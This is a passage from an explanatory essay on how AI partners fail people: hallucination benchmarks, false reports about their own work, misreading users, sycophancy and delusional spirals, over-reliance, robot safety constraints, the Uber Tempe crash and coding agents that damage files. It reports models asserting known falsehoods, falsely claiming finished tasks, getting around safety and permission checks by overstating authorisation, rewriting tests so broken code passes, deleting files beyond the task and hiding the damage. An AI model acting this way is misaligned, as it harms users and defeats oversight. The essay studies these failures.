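| Claude Opus 4.5 | SimpleQA | 37% | 30% | 33% | 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | ECLeKTic (multilingual) | about 33% | 12% | 55% | about 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | AA-Omniscience | 57% | about 37% | about 6% | about 39% |

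The website quotes an 86 per cent "hallucination rate" for GPT-5.5, but this covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. Those questions made up 43 per cent of the test, so hallucinated answers made up about 37 per cent of the whole test.

The last column matters most to a person who has just received an answer. Claude Opus 4.5 gave far fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but mainly because it declined more questions. When it answered, it was wrong almost as often as GPT-5. Comparisons between tests are unreliable because the questions differ in difficulty. All three tests also use questions that are hard for these systems, so the rates are a poor guide to errors on everyday requests, especially when the AI partner can look things up.

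Newer systems do not always make fewer false statements. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 did markedly better on hallucination than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the system declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was slightly lower, though within the margin of error. If the net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, as in an earlier Anthropic card that Kalai and colleagues describe, the extra answers were wrong about as often as they were right.

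A question can also rest on a false premise. An AI partner that accepts the premise may give a detailed answer that reinforces the person's mistake. In tests of such questions, Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

AI partners sometimes state things they know to be false. Anthropic found that when Mythos 5.1 judged the harm to be low, it was more likely than recent Claude systems to follow a developer's instructions to assert something it knew to be false. More training data or better calibration would not prevent this. Sycophancy is a related case in which the pressure comes from the user.

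### False reports about the partner's own work

An AI partner that acts as well as talks also reports on its own actions. For example, it may say that it has fixed the bug, run the tests or read the file. A collaborator relies heavily on these reports, because the point of handing over a task is that the collaborator doesn't have to do it.

The argument about once-only facts does not apply to a false report of this kind, because the agent usually has a record of what it did, whereas nobody can check an unknown birthday against the training text. Kalai and Vempala make a similar point about summaries and translations. A system that can check statements against a source it has can filter out the false ones, so there is no clear statistical reason for such errors.

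SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real software problems, gives an agent the same score for admitting it could not find a repair as for submitting a broken one. An agent trained on tasks scored this way gains nothing by admitting failure. If the grader relies partly on the agent's account of its work, a false claim of success may even earn points.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its earlier systems to falsely claim to have completed a task, or to invent inputs it never received. This is encouraging, but users cannot tell from a comparison with earlier systems how many false reports to expect. In fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored, Anthropic also found that the system got around safety checks or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

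Tests can miss such behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures in its own tests of the system's behaviour does not establish that the system is reliable across settings. An agent that reports honestly on short programming tasks may still report falsely at the end of a long one, when it has more to keep track of and the user is less likely to check.

### When later steps depend on a falsehood

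A false statement from an AI partner can do more harm than "I don't know" because the person may keep working without realizing there is a problem to fix. Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who were fined $5,000 after submitting legal research containing cases that a language model had invented. The lawyers believed the cases were real. If the system had told them it could find no suitable case, they could have looked elsewhere or changed their argument before submitting it.

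Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of twenty reports has an independent 2 per cent chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 33 per cent. Checking every report may still not seem worthwhile. Suppose a check takes one minute and a false report that goes unnoticed wastes thirty minutes. Checking saves time on average only if more than one report in thirty is false, so a person who knows the rate is one in fifty has good reason to skip the checks. She will discover the false report only when something that depends on it goes wrong, and she may have to work back through several steps to find the cause.

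An early falsehood can also lead to others. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier researchers listed such "snowballing" among the causes of hallucination. In joint work, the person can unknowingly reinforce the first falsehood. Suppose a kitchen assistant falsely reports that it has heated the oven. The cook puts the pizza in and says it will be ready in ten minutes. If the assistant's model of the cook treats her remark as independent evidence that the oven is hot, the assistant will become more confident that it is, even though she believes this only because the assistant told her.

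## How do AI partners mislead people they misread?

An accurate answer can still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a cook decides that her oven is broken, when someone has only switched it off at the wall. She asks her AI partner for a dinner that doesn't need an oven. The partner gives her a good recipe for the hob but doesn't question whether the oven is broken, and the next day she orders a new one. The partner knew enough about cooking, but it failed her because it never considered that her request might come from a mistake.

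### Requests based on a false belief

*BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in programming. A user runs a Python program and sees only an error message about a missing package, which is a bundle of ready-made code. He asks his AI partner to reinstall the package. The package is already on the computer, but the program is running in a Python environment that doesn't include it, so reinstalling it doesn't fix the error. A partner that considered why he wanted this would check which environment was active and switch to the right one.

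Requests like his seem to be common. Ruan and colleagues examined records of real programmers working with AI agents and judged about 47 per cent of their instructions to be incomplete or incorrect for what the task needed. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of these cases. In most of the others, they followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification. Asking can be a sensible response, so the agents failed in fewer than 81 per cent of these cases.

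The BASIS benchmark contains 390 such cases, drawn from programming, education, culture and personal preferences. A language model wrote the false beliefs and the requests, using material from existing data sets. The researchers gave each AI system what the user had seen and asked for, then scored it separately on working out what the user believed, describing the user's relevant background (the "profile"), and solving the problem. In a second version, they told the system to infer the belief and the profile first, then use both in its solution. The table shows the average scores, out of 100, across the four subjects.

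| System | Belief | Profile | Solution | Solution when told to infer belief and profile first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56 | 33 | 42 | 48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46 | 29 | 33 | 38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46 | 24 | 24 | 37 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45 | 27 | 20 | 31 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 17 | 14 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 26 | 11 | 5 | 11 |

The first three columns use different checklists, so a belief score of 46 and a solution score of 24 do not prove that GPT-5.6 Sol understood users better than it helped them. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because the system had the same information both times, and it solved the problem better when it had to think about the user first. Thinking for longer was not enough, since GPT-5.6 Sol had a solution score of 26 when told only to reason step by step. However, Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly worse on questions about preferences when told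 to think about the user first.

Ruan and colleagues also tried supplying the belief and profile directly. Correct ones generally improved the solutions. When they supplied another user's instead, every system did worse on average than it had with nothing added, so a wrong model of the user can be worse than none. Supplying ten turns of earlier conversation helped far more than supplying a correct belief and profile, and raised the solution scores of the four best systems to between 62 and 69. But a conversation also contains facts about the task, so a better picture of the user may account for only part of that improvement.

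Qwen3.8 27B scored the answers, including its own. It did not rank itself first, and people who checked a sample of 300 answers agreed with 83 to 87 per cent of its scores. A larger concern is that users invented by a language model may not make the mistakes that real users make.

In one case, a cook used to miso and curry paste tried to dissolve Chinese sesame paste in boiling water, as if it were stock, and asked how to make it blend. InternLM, a language model, suggested egg yolk or cornstarch, the kind of answer Ruan and colleagues call "premise-blind repair". Egg yolk might have helped the paste blend, which would have left the cook even surer that she was using it correctly. GPT-5 told her that the paste didn't belong in the pot and explained how to prepare it.

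### Expecting people to choose rationally

A partner also needs some idea of how people make choices. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested what language models assume about this in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*. They used 9,831 problems, each answered by at least 15 people, that offered a choice between two gambles, such as a certain $5 or a 50 per cent chance of $10. They asked five language models to predict people's choices, then compared the predictions with the actual choices and with a standard rule of rational choice. The rule is to take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by its probability).

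When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before it answered, its predictions of people's choices had a correlation of 0.94 with the rational rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with the rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. More capable language models generally predicted more rational choices. Without written reasoning, the predictions matched neither people's choices nor the rule well, and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's real choices than its predictions for people were.

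An error like this can distort advice. Suppose a cook pays £30 to insure a £200 mixer with a 5 per cent chance of breaking. People tend to avoid small risks of loss, even at a high price. But a partner that expects her to follow the rational rule must conclude that losing the mixer would cost her at least £600, because 5 per cent of £600 is £30. It might then tell her that she obviously treasures the mixer and should buy a more expensive one next time.

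In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues showed language models 47 choices someone had made between sets of sweets, and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's rankings correlated at 0.97 with those of people who had done the same task. Like the models, people interpret others' choices as more rational than they are. A user might therefore believe a partner's misreading of her, because she tends to make the same mistake about others and cannot easily spot it.

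These results come from 2024 language models and artificial gambles. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) partly retests them. Language models told to act like humans reproduced human biases. However, the strength of a person's bias can depend on how much else she has to keep in mind, and in most cases the models failed to reproduce this effect. A partner like that may predict that people make a certain mistake, but not when a tired or busy user is likely to make it.

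### Confusing what the user believes with what is true

To help the programmer with the import error, a partner has to distinguish his belief that the package is missing from the fact that it isn't. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with simple questions. A user might write that he believes cracking his knuckles will give him arthritis, then ask whether he believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the belief is true. A language model that replies that knuckle-cracking is harmless has answered a question about arthritis instead of the one about what the user believes.

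*Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Suzgun et al., 2025) reports how 24 language models answered 13,000 questions. All the models had trouble acknowledging that a user held a false belief. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.2 per cent when the user's belief was true to 64.4 per cent when it was false, and DeepSeek R1's fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent. Yet models released from May 2024 onwards could tell true statements from false ones about 91 per cent of the time, according to Nature Asia's press release of the same title (2025). When models failed to acknowledge a belief, they corrected it instead.

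The same language models did much better with other people's beliefs. Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* that the newer models were right 95 per cent of the time about a third person's false belief and 62.6 per cent of the time about the user's. They can evidently represent a false belief. They may do worse with the user's beliefs because developers train them to correct users, so a user's false statement triggers a correction even when the user has asked something else.

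Many people with sore knuckles would want a correction, and the tests do not show that the corrections were unhelpful. But a partner sometimes needs to acknowledge the belief first. Nature Asia gives the example of mental health care, where a patient's false belief can matter for diagnosis and treatment.

A partner that handles simple sentences about Mary may still fail when it has to infer what someone knows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* tested 41 openly available language models on stories that only imply what a character knows. Only 34 per cent of them were sensitive to whether a character knew about a change, though larger models were more sensitive.

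### Sycophancy

A partner can also confuse belief and fact in the other direction, by letting the user's belief replace the facts. This is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic partner may read the user's opinion correctly, but it wrongly treats that opinion as a guide to what the answer should be. It can pick up this habit from training on users' ratings.

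Estimates of how often this happens vary widely, partly because researchers measure different things. One method is to challenge a model's answer and see whether it changes. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which ten language models changed 46 per cent of their answers after the user asked only whether they were sure. Some of those changes may have corrected mistakes. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, uses rebuttals of four strengths, and its figures suggest that widely used systems give in 50 to 70 per cent of the time. That range is only a rough guide, because *Are You Sure You're Sure?* audits SycEval and reports two features of the test that could distort the result.

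Another method is to state an opinion at the start. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) used 300 philosophical questions with two possible answers, one of which matched the opinion the user had just expressed. Qwen 3 32B chose the user's answer 84 per cent of the time and Gemma 2 27B 59.7 per cent of the time. The study showed every question twice with the answers in opposite orders, so a system that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50 per cent. Gemma had a strong tendency to do that, which makes its figure less alarming than it looks. Philosophers also disagree about many of these questions, so agreeing with the user is not necessarily wrong.

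An average over many questions can also hide the cases that matter most. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) measured how far a user's opinion shifted the answers of ten language models, and grouped the questions by how settled each model's own answer was. A fairly confident opinion shifted answers by 39.7 percentage points more when the model was undecided than when it had given the same answer every time. Claude Opus 5 did not shift at all, while Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 17.5 points even on questions it had answered consistently.

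Most questions in that test were settled, which pulls the average down. If 200 settled questions shift by 5 points and 40 undecided ones shift by 45, the average shift is about 12 points. But people often consult a partner because a decision is difficult, and for a borderline case the relevant figure would be 45. In those cases, the user's own opinion may largely determine the advice that she believes is a second opinion.

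*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared language models by release date and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024 (p = .136), though the first few models were moderately less sycophantic than later ones. Every model gave more considerations for the user's view than against it, and on average they all agreed with and flattered their users.

### Can agreement mislead a perfect reasoner?

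Some people have come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with a chatbot. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mentions almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project. In one, an accountant named Eugene Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

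To rule out poor reasoning as the cause of such cases, Chandra and colleagues imagine a user who reasons perfectly, in the sense that she always applies Bayes' rule correctly. In their example, vaccines are safe, but she starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that they are dangerous. Each round of conversation has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion, and how often she voices each one depends on her confidence in it. If she is 60 per cent confident that vaccines are dangerous, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says so.
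2. The chatbot privately collects two news items. Because vaccines are safe, each item has a 60 per cent chance of being reassuring and a 40 per cent chance of being alarming. If vaccines were dangerous, it would be the other way round.
3. The chatbot reports one item. With probability π it acts as a sycophant and reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing an item if necessary. Otherwise, it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
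4. The user updates her belief. She knows how common alarming news would be in each case, and she assumes that the chatbot always picks at random and tells the truth.

Only that last assumption is wrong. Each alarming report multiplies her estimate of the odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so three in a row raise her confidence from 50 per cent to 60, then 69, then 77 per cent. Once she has had twelve more alarming reports than reassuring ones, she is over 99 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, which Chandra and colleagues call a catastrophic spiral.

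With an honest chatbot, chance alone produces such a run for fewer than 1 per cent of users. With a chatbot that is always sycophantic, everything depends on the opinion she happens to voice first, and the spiral catches half of all users. Between these extremes, the probability that a report is alarming is

πq + 0.4(1 − π)

where q is her current confidence that vaccines are dangerous. If π is 0.6, near the middle of the range from SycEval, this exceeds a half as soon as q is above 57 per cent. Past that point, the reports push her further from the truth on average. A single alarming report at the start takes her to 60 per cent.

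Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of 11 values of π. Even at π = 0.1, catastrophic spirals were significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. A chatbot that invented items at random, whatever the user had said, caused fewer spirals than the sycophant at every π above zero, because its inventions did not build on the user's growing suspicion.

They then tested two remedies. The first stops the chatbot from inventing anything, so it can only choose which of the two true items to report. There is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of the two items is alarming (1 − 0.6²), so a sycophantic chatbot can usually find a true report that supports the user's fear. When π is 0.6, the user has to be about 85 per cent confident, instead of 57, before the reports push her further from the truth on average. Spirals became rarer in the simulations, but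 a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth still caused significantly more of them than an honest one.

The second remedy is to warn the user. She knows exactly how the chatbot works but not the value of π, so she has to infer both π and whether vaccines are dangerous. The warning made spirals much rarer. If the chatbot is very sycophantic, she soon notices that it always agrees with her and stops trusting it. But when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, spirals were still significantly more common than with an honest chatbot. Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either. A warned user was more vulnerable to a sycophant that told only the truth than to one that made things up, probably because selective use of facts is harder to detect.

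The remaining risk to a warned user is small. By Bayes' rule, a reasoner who starts at 50 per cent and has the right assumptions can reach 99 per cent confidence in a false claim at most about one time in 99. This limit applies to the warned user if one averages over all the values of π that she considers possible, but not to the unwarned user, whose assumption about the chatbot is false. Even so, Chandra and colleagues quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who pointed out that 0.1 per cent of a billion users is a million people.

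The argument depends on strong assumptions, including that the chatbot is the user's only source of information for 100 rounds and that she treats each report as independent evidence. A real user might consult someone else, such as a nurse. She would also start by giving far less than a 50 per cent chance to a belief such as being trapped in a false universe. Chandra and colleagues say that a lower starting point makes spirals rarer but leaves the overall pattern unchanged.

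They also suggest that real people could resist no better than their ideal reasoner. That is true only of people who trust the chatbot as much as she does, and someone who ignored it would do better. But people who grow suspicious of a chatbot don't always distance themselves from it. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was telling him what he wanted to hear, and he continued to spiral.

Evidence from ordinary decisions is more reassuring. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports an experiment in which chatbots made more sycophantic than usual did not polarise people's choices. This suggests that the spiral is not the usual result of talking to a flattering chatbot. It does not contradict the documented cases, because a result for a whole group can miss harm to a few unusual users. The simulations by Chandra and colleagues show how a spiral could happen to a careful person, but they cannot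 measure how often it does.

### When people trust an answer too much

The unwarned user goes wrong because her model of the chatbot is inaccurate. Real users can make a similar mistake about a single answer. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap that can exist between a system's confidence and the confidence users read into its answers. A partner that is 60 per cent sure how long a pie needs may write "Bake for 40 minutes", and the cook may take that as near certainty. Even perfect calibration would not help her, because she never sees the 60 per cent.

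Explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it is correct, according to a 2021 study described in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist interviewed for the article, argues that explanations often create an illusion of understanding without getting people to think critically.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) measured over-reliance in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans by AI agents. Some people worked alone. Others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet, each with a short rationale, or worked through a task that Gemini had divided into parts and partly filled in. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

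People's overall accuracy barely changed with AI suggestions. It was 62.5 per cent without help, 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's. But people with help made different mistakes, because their answers became more like the AI system's and they corrected fewer of its errors. On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.7 per cent without help to 20.6 per cent with its suggestions. With Gemini, it fell from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent. On questions that the AI system got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 points with Gemini.

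This happened even though Shi and colleagues had tried to discourage deference by showing Sonnet's suggestions in random order and hiding its confidence. When Sonnet's top-ranked answer was wrong but another suggestion was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time on one set of questions and 16 per cent on another. Gemini was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of each task to the person, but on one set of factual questions it filled in 96 per cent of the parts itself, so people mostly reviewed its work.

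Shi and colleagues caution that they compared groups and did not establish that the help caused the difference. The assistants also could not search the web, while the versions used as the standard could on two of the eight question sets. On one of those two sets, people's accuracy was 26 points lower with Sonnet's suggestions. On a question set about bias and fairness, accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either kind of help. People who follow an AI partner too readily still benefit from it on tasks where it is usually right.

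Another approach is to make people think before they accept a suggestion. Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested small obstacles, such as a checklist or a delay before the user can respond, which they call cognitive forcing functions. According to Communications of the ACM, they recruited 200 people online and had a simulated AI give some deliberately wrong suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, people did better with the obstacles than with explanations, but they disliked the obstacles. Riva expects doctors and lawyers to tolerate such obstacles when a lot is at stake, but he thinks people using AI for everyday tasks will usually give up on a system that makes them work harder.

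The benefits were also uneven, with people who already tended to reason carefully gaining the most. In another study, by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft, people relied more on AI when they were short of time or knew little about the subject. A hurried beginner is therefore especially likely to accept a wrong answer, and a checklist may do little for her if she isn't inclined to reason carefully. Buçinca's group has since built a system that asks users questions to predict how much they will rely on it. It intervenes more when it predicts heavy reliance, so it can protect a beginner only if it correctly identifies her as one.

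## Why do AI partners break safety constraints?

A safety constraint is a limit that an AI partner must not cross, whatever its task. Some constraints are explicit, such as a cook's instruction never to serve nuts to a certain guest. Others are implicit, such as not handing someone a pan hot enough to burn them.

A designer can build a constraint into a partner as a heavy penalty or as a fixed limit. Suppose the kitchen assistant's reward function gives +10 for dinner by seven and −1,000 for serving nuts to the guest. At five to seven, the assistant finds an unlabelled jar of pesto and estimates a 0.5 per cent chance that it contains nuts. The expected penalty is 5, which is less than the 10 it stands to gain, so it serves the pesto. A fixed limit rules out this trade. The assistant may then consider only plans for which

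P(harm | plan) ≤ limit

If the limit is 0.1 per cent, the assistant leaves the jar alone. But it still has to use its models to estimate the probability of harm. If its world model gives a 0.05 per cent chance of nuts when the real chance is 5 per cent, the pesto passes the check and the guest could fall ill.

### Side effects, unsafe exploration and changed conditions

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had to discuss accidents mainly through imaginary examples, such as a cleaning robot. Three of the problems they described directly concern safety constraints.

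Side effects are damage that isn't included in the objective, such as a broken vase. A designer could add a penalty for breaking vases, but she cannot list everything in the room. She could instead penalise every change to the surroundings, but Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot trained this way might resist changes made by anyone else. A kitchen robot, for example, might try to stop the cook from using up the flour.

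Unsafe exploration means trying actions to learn what they do, as the robot did when it pushed a wet mop into an electrical outlet. Designers can block known dangers in advance, but this works only if the dangers are few and the designers have thought of them all.

Changed conditions are another form of distribution shift. If the cleaning robot has never seen a pet, it might try to wash one with soap. Amodei and colleagues warn that learning systems often remain confident in unfamiliar conditions, so they give no sign that they are about to make a mistake.

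These categories describe how an accident comes about, but to choose a repair, a designer also needs to know what the partner got wrong. Suppose the kitchen assistant burns the cook with a hot pan. It may have mispredicted her, expecting her to step left when she stepped right. It may not have known the constraint against passing people hot metal. Or it may have misjudged what its action would do, because it believed the pan had cooled. The broken vase is a case of an unknown constraint, and the wet mop is a case of a misjudged action. None of the three categories is mainly about predicting people, which matters most when a machine moves among them.

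### A robot that notices when its predictions fail

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small drone crossing a room where someone is walking. The drone's human model treats her as heading straight for a known destination. It scores each step she could take by how directly the step leads there, and the Boltzmann formula turns the scores into probabilities. The drone then calculates how likely she is to be in each part of the room at each future moment. It rejects any path if the chance of coming too close to her is above 1 per cent at any moment.

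The drone's model of the person will sometimes be wrong. She may walk round a coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about, or head for a place that isn't on its list. Fisac and colleagues have the drone keep re-estimating β from the way she moves, instead of trying to add every possible spill and destination to the model. They treat β as a measure of how well the model explains her movements, rather than of how reliably she chooses. Surprising steps lower the estimate of β, and a lower β spreads the predictions over more directions.

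Suppose a robot expects a pedestrian to walk straight to a door. It considers two values of β, 3 if its model of the pedestrian is good and 0.3 if the model is poor.

| Pedestrian's move | Value | Probability if β = 3 | Probability if β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | 0 | 95.0% | 43.7% |
| Slightly off course | −1 | 4.7% | 32.4% |
| Across the robot's path | −2 | 0.2% | 24.0% |

The robot starts with a belief of 0.9 in β = 3 and 0.1 in β = 0.3. It therefore puts the chance of a move across its path at

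0.9 × 0.0024 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.026

If the robot accepts risks of up to 5 per cent, it carries on at this 2.6 per cent. Then, while she is still some way off, she makes that move. Bayes' rule multiplies the robot's earlier belief in each value of β by the probability that value gave to her move. The results are 0.0021 for β = 3 and 0.024 for β = 0.3, so the belief in β = 0.3 rises to 0.92. The predicted chance that she will make the same move again rises to 22 per cent, and the robot keeps clear. A robot with β fixed at 3 still predicts a 0.2 per cent chance and carries on, however often she makes the move.

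Confidence recovers more slowly than it falls, because a step straight ahead is fairly likely under either value of β. After that one surprise, she has to take six such steps before the belief in β = 0.3 falls back to about 0.1. In Fisac and colleagues' version, observations also count for less as they age, so the effect of an early surprise on the predictions fades.

The result also depends on the limit. With a limit of 1 per cent, the robot in this example would have kept clear from the start. A stricter limit protects people better but can leave a robot hardly able to move in a shared room. Fisac and colleagues leave the choice of limit to the designer or operator.

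To test the method, they recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a drone flying through the room during each one. They compared their drone, which adjusted β, with one that always treated its human model as reliable (β = 10) and one that always treated it as unreliable (β = 0.05). When people walked straight to a destination in the drones' human model, all three drones did about equally well. When people walked around a coffee spill, the adjusting drone almost always kept a safe distance and reached its own destination sooner than the other two, which came closer to the people. When people headed somewhere unexpected, the three drones kept similar distances, but the adjusting drone reached its destination several seconds faster.

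The drone that always assigned low confidence to its model of people came closer to them than the drone that adjusted its confidence, possibly because it spread its predictions over so many places that few seemed risky enough to avoid.

The 1 per cent limit is also less strict than it sounds, because the drone treats the risk at the most dangerous moment as the risk of the whole flight. A flight with ten moments at 0.9 per cent each would pass, although its total risk could be as high as 9 per cent. Fisac and colleagues accept this because the drone keeps replanning as it flies. Their test also used recordings of walkers, who could not react to the simulated drone, so it leaves out how people and robots adjust to each other.

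To handle errors in the drone's own flight, the researchers calculated in advance the farthest it could stray from its planned path and kept that whole area clear. This approach works less well for people. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) points out that a robot that allows for everything a person could physically do may be overly cautious. The paper's method widens the range of expected movements only when confidence in the human model is low.

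### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing her bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that the car's driving system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her or predicted her path. When the system first detected her, the car was travelling at 45 miles an hour and was about 110 metres away, far enough to stop with fairly gentle braking.

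Uber's self-driving system had a poor model of pedestrians. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the system could not classify anything as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. It kept reclassifying Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It assumed she was travelling along the next lane in the same direction as the car when it classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle, and that she was standing still when it classified her as an unknown object.

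Each time the classification changed, the system treated her as a new object and lost its record of where she had been, which it needed to work out which way she was moving. It identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before the impact. The car was then little more than 20 metres away, and stopping in time would have taken close to the hardest braking a car can manage. The design also prevented the system from braking hard in an emergency it could no longer avoid, and relied on the human operator to step in.

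The system made the same kind of mistake as Freedman and colleagues' robot, because its list of things the person might do left out what she was doing. A method like Fisac and colleagues' could in principle have made the car more cautious as she kept moving in ways it had not predicted. But that method would have needed a continuous record of her movements, which this system discarded each time it changed her label.

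The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the failed prediction, as the probable cause. She wasn't watching because she had been distracted by her phone throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB also listed contributing factors, including Uber's inadequate safety culture, Herzberg's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

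The operator's distraction suggests that Uber was also wrong about people, because it relied on someone staying alert in a car that mostly drove itself. People tend to stop paying attention to machines that usually work. The NTSB calls this automation complacency and found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk. Uber had also switched off the car manufacturer's collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them, so pedestrians had less protection when the operator looked away.

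### Coding agents that damage files

An AI agent that writes software can run hundreds of commands on a user's computer with the user's permissions. Most of its constraints are unspoken, since few people think to tell it not to erase their personal documents.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate a possible attack, and 83 describe a weakness without showing that it did any damage. The language model was a cause in 168 reports, shortcomings in the software around it in 218, and the way users approved the agent's actions in 105. These counts overlap because one report can have several causes.

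| What the language model did | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pursued the wrong goal | 76 | Deleted files that the user had asked it to archive |
| Went beyond the scope of the task | 50 | Deleted all the project's code when asked to delete only the files it had created |
| Ignored an instruction | 38 | Skipped the user's rules while working on a problem |
| Lost an instruction | 28 | No longer had the instruction after the software shortened a long session |
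| Used a tool incorrectly | 27 | Erased the user's home folder while trying to delete a file named "~" |

The erased home folder is a clear case of misjudging an action. The agent had the right goal, but its command didn't mark "~" as an ordinary file name, and on many computers that symbol also stands for the user's home folder.

Lost instructions are the clearest cases of an agent not knowing a constraint. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software condenses long sessions and may drop an instruction from the first hour. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better language model alone cannot solve this, because the instruction is no longer there to follow. When an agent ignores an instruction that it still has, the cause may be its models of the world or of people, or what its training rewarded.

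The two largest groups are harder to interpret. An agent that deletes files instead of archiving them may have misread the user. But Zhong and colleagues also count agents that rewrote a test so faulty software would pass. Such an agent may have understood the user but had an objective that only required the test to pass.

Some constraints are missing from the start because nobody states them. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) assigns one main cause to each of 199 incidents involving AI agents. In 27 of them, an agent took a drastic step that a human process would have guarded with a confirmation, a limit or narrower permissions. For example, coding agents published internal screenshots under employees' accounts. An employee would probably have known to ask first. In another 25 incidents, an agent acted on the wrong target, such as the wrong folder, recipient or amount.

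Agents often fail to notice the damage. In the incidents and demonstrated attacks where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, 68 per cent of agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Another 21 per cent recognised the harm and apologised, and 11 per cent gave a false account of what happened. One agent reported "No problems occurred" immediately after erasing a file. An agent that misses the damage may base its next steps on files that no longer exist, and it cannot warn the user to stop before the loss gets worse. Where the outcome was known, some or all of the loss was permanent in 40 per cent of cases.

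Tests can miss this damage too. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents removed the wrong file because they hadn't checked which other files depended on it. On file-management tasks, they altered unrelated files in up to 21.5 per cent of cases. They often still appeared to complete the task, so a test that checked only the result would have passed them.

Public reports are not a random sample. People are more likely to write about a wiped drive than about a session without problems, and popular products attract more reports. The figure of 168 out of 290 therefore does not show that language models cause 58 per cent of all such failures, and it cannot be used to estimate how often an ordinary user will lose a file. An AI agent did much of the labelling, although the researchers labelled 100 reports themselves and reviewed the agent's work.

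Failures look less dramatic in records of ordinary use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examined 20,574 real sessions. Of the failures it identified, 10.2 per cent involved an agent doing more than the developer had asked, and 2.9 per cent involved errors such as a wrong file path or a malformed command. Lost context caused 4.3 per cent. In 39 per cent of the cases where an agent did too much, it had also misread the developer's intentions, for example by treating a question about the code as permission to change it. This suggests that a poor model of people explains some overreach but perhaps not most of it.

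The agents themselves corrected about a fifth of their wrong paths and malformed commands, often because the computer reported an error immediately. A command that deletes the wrong file may produce no error message.

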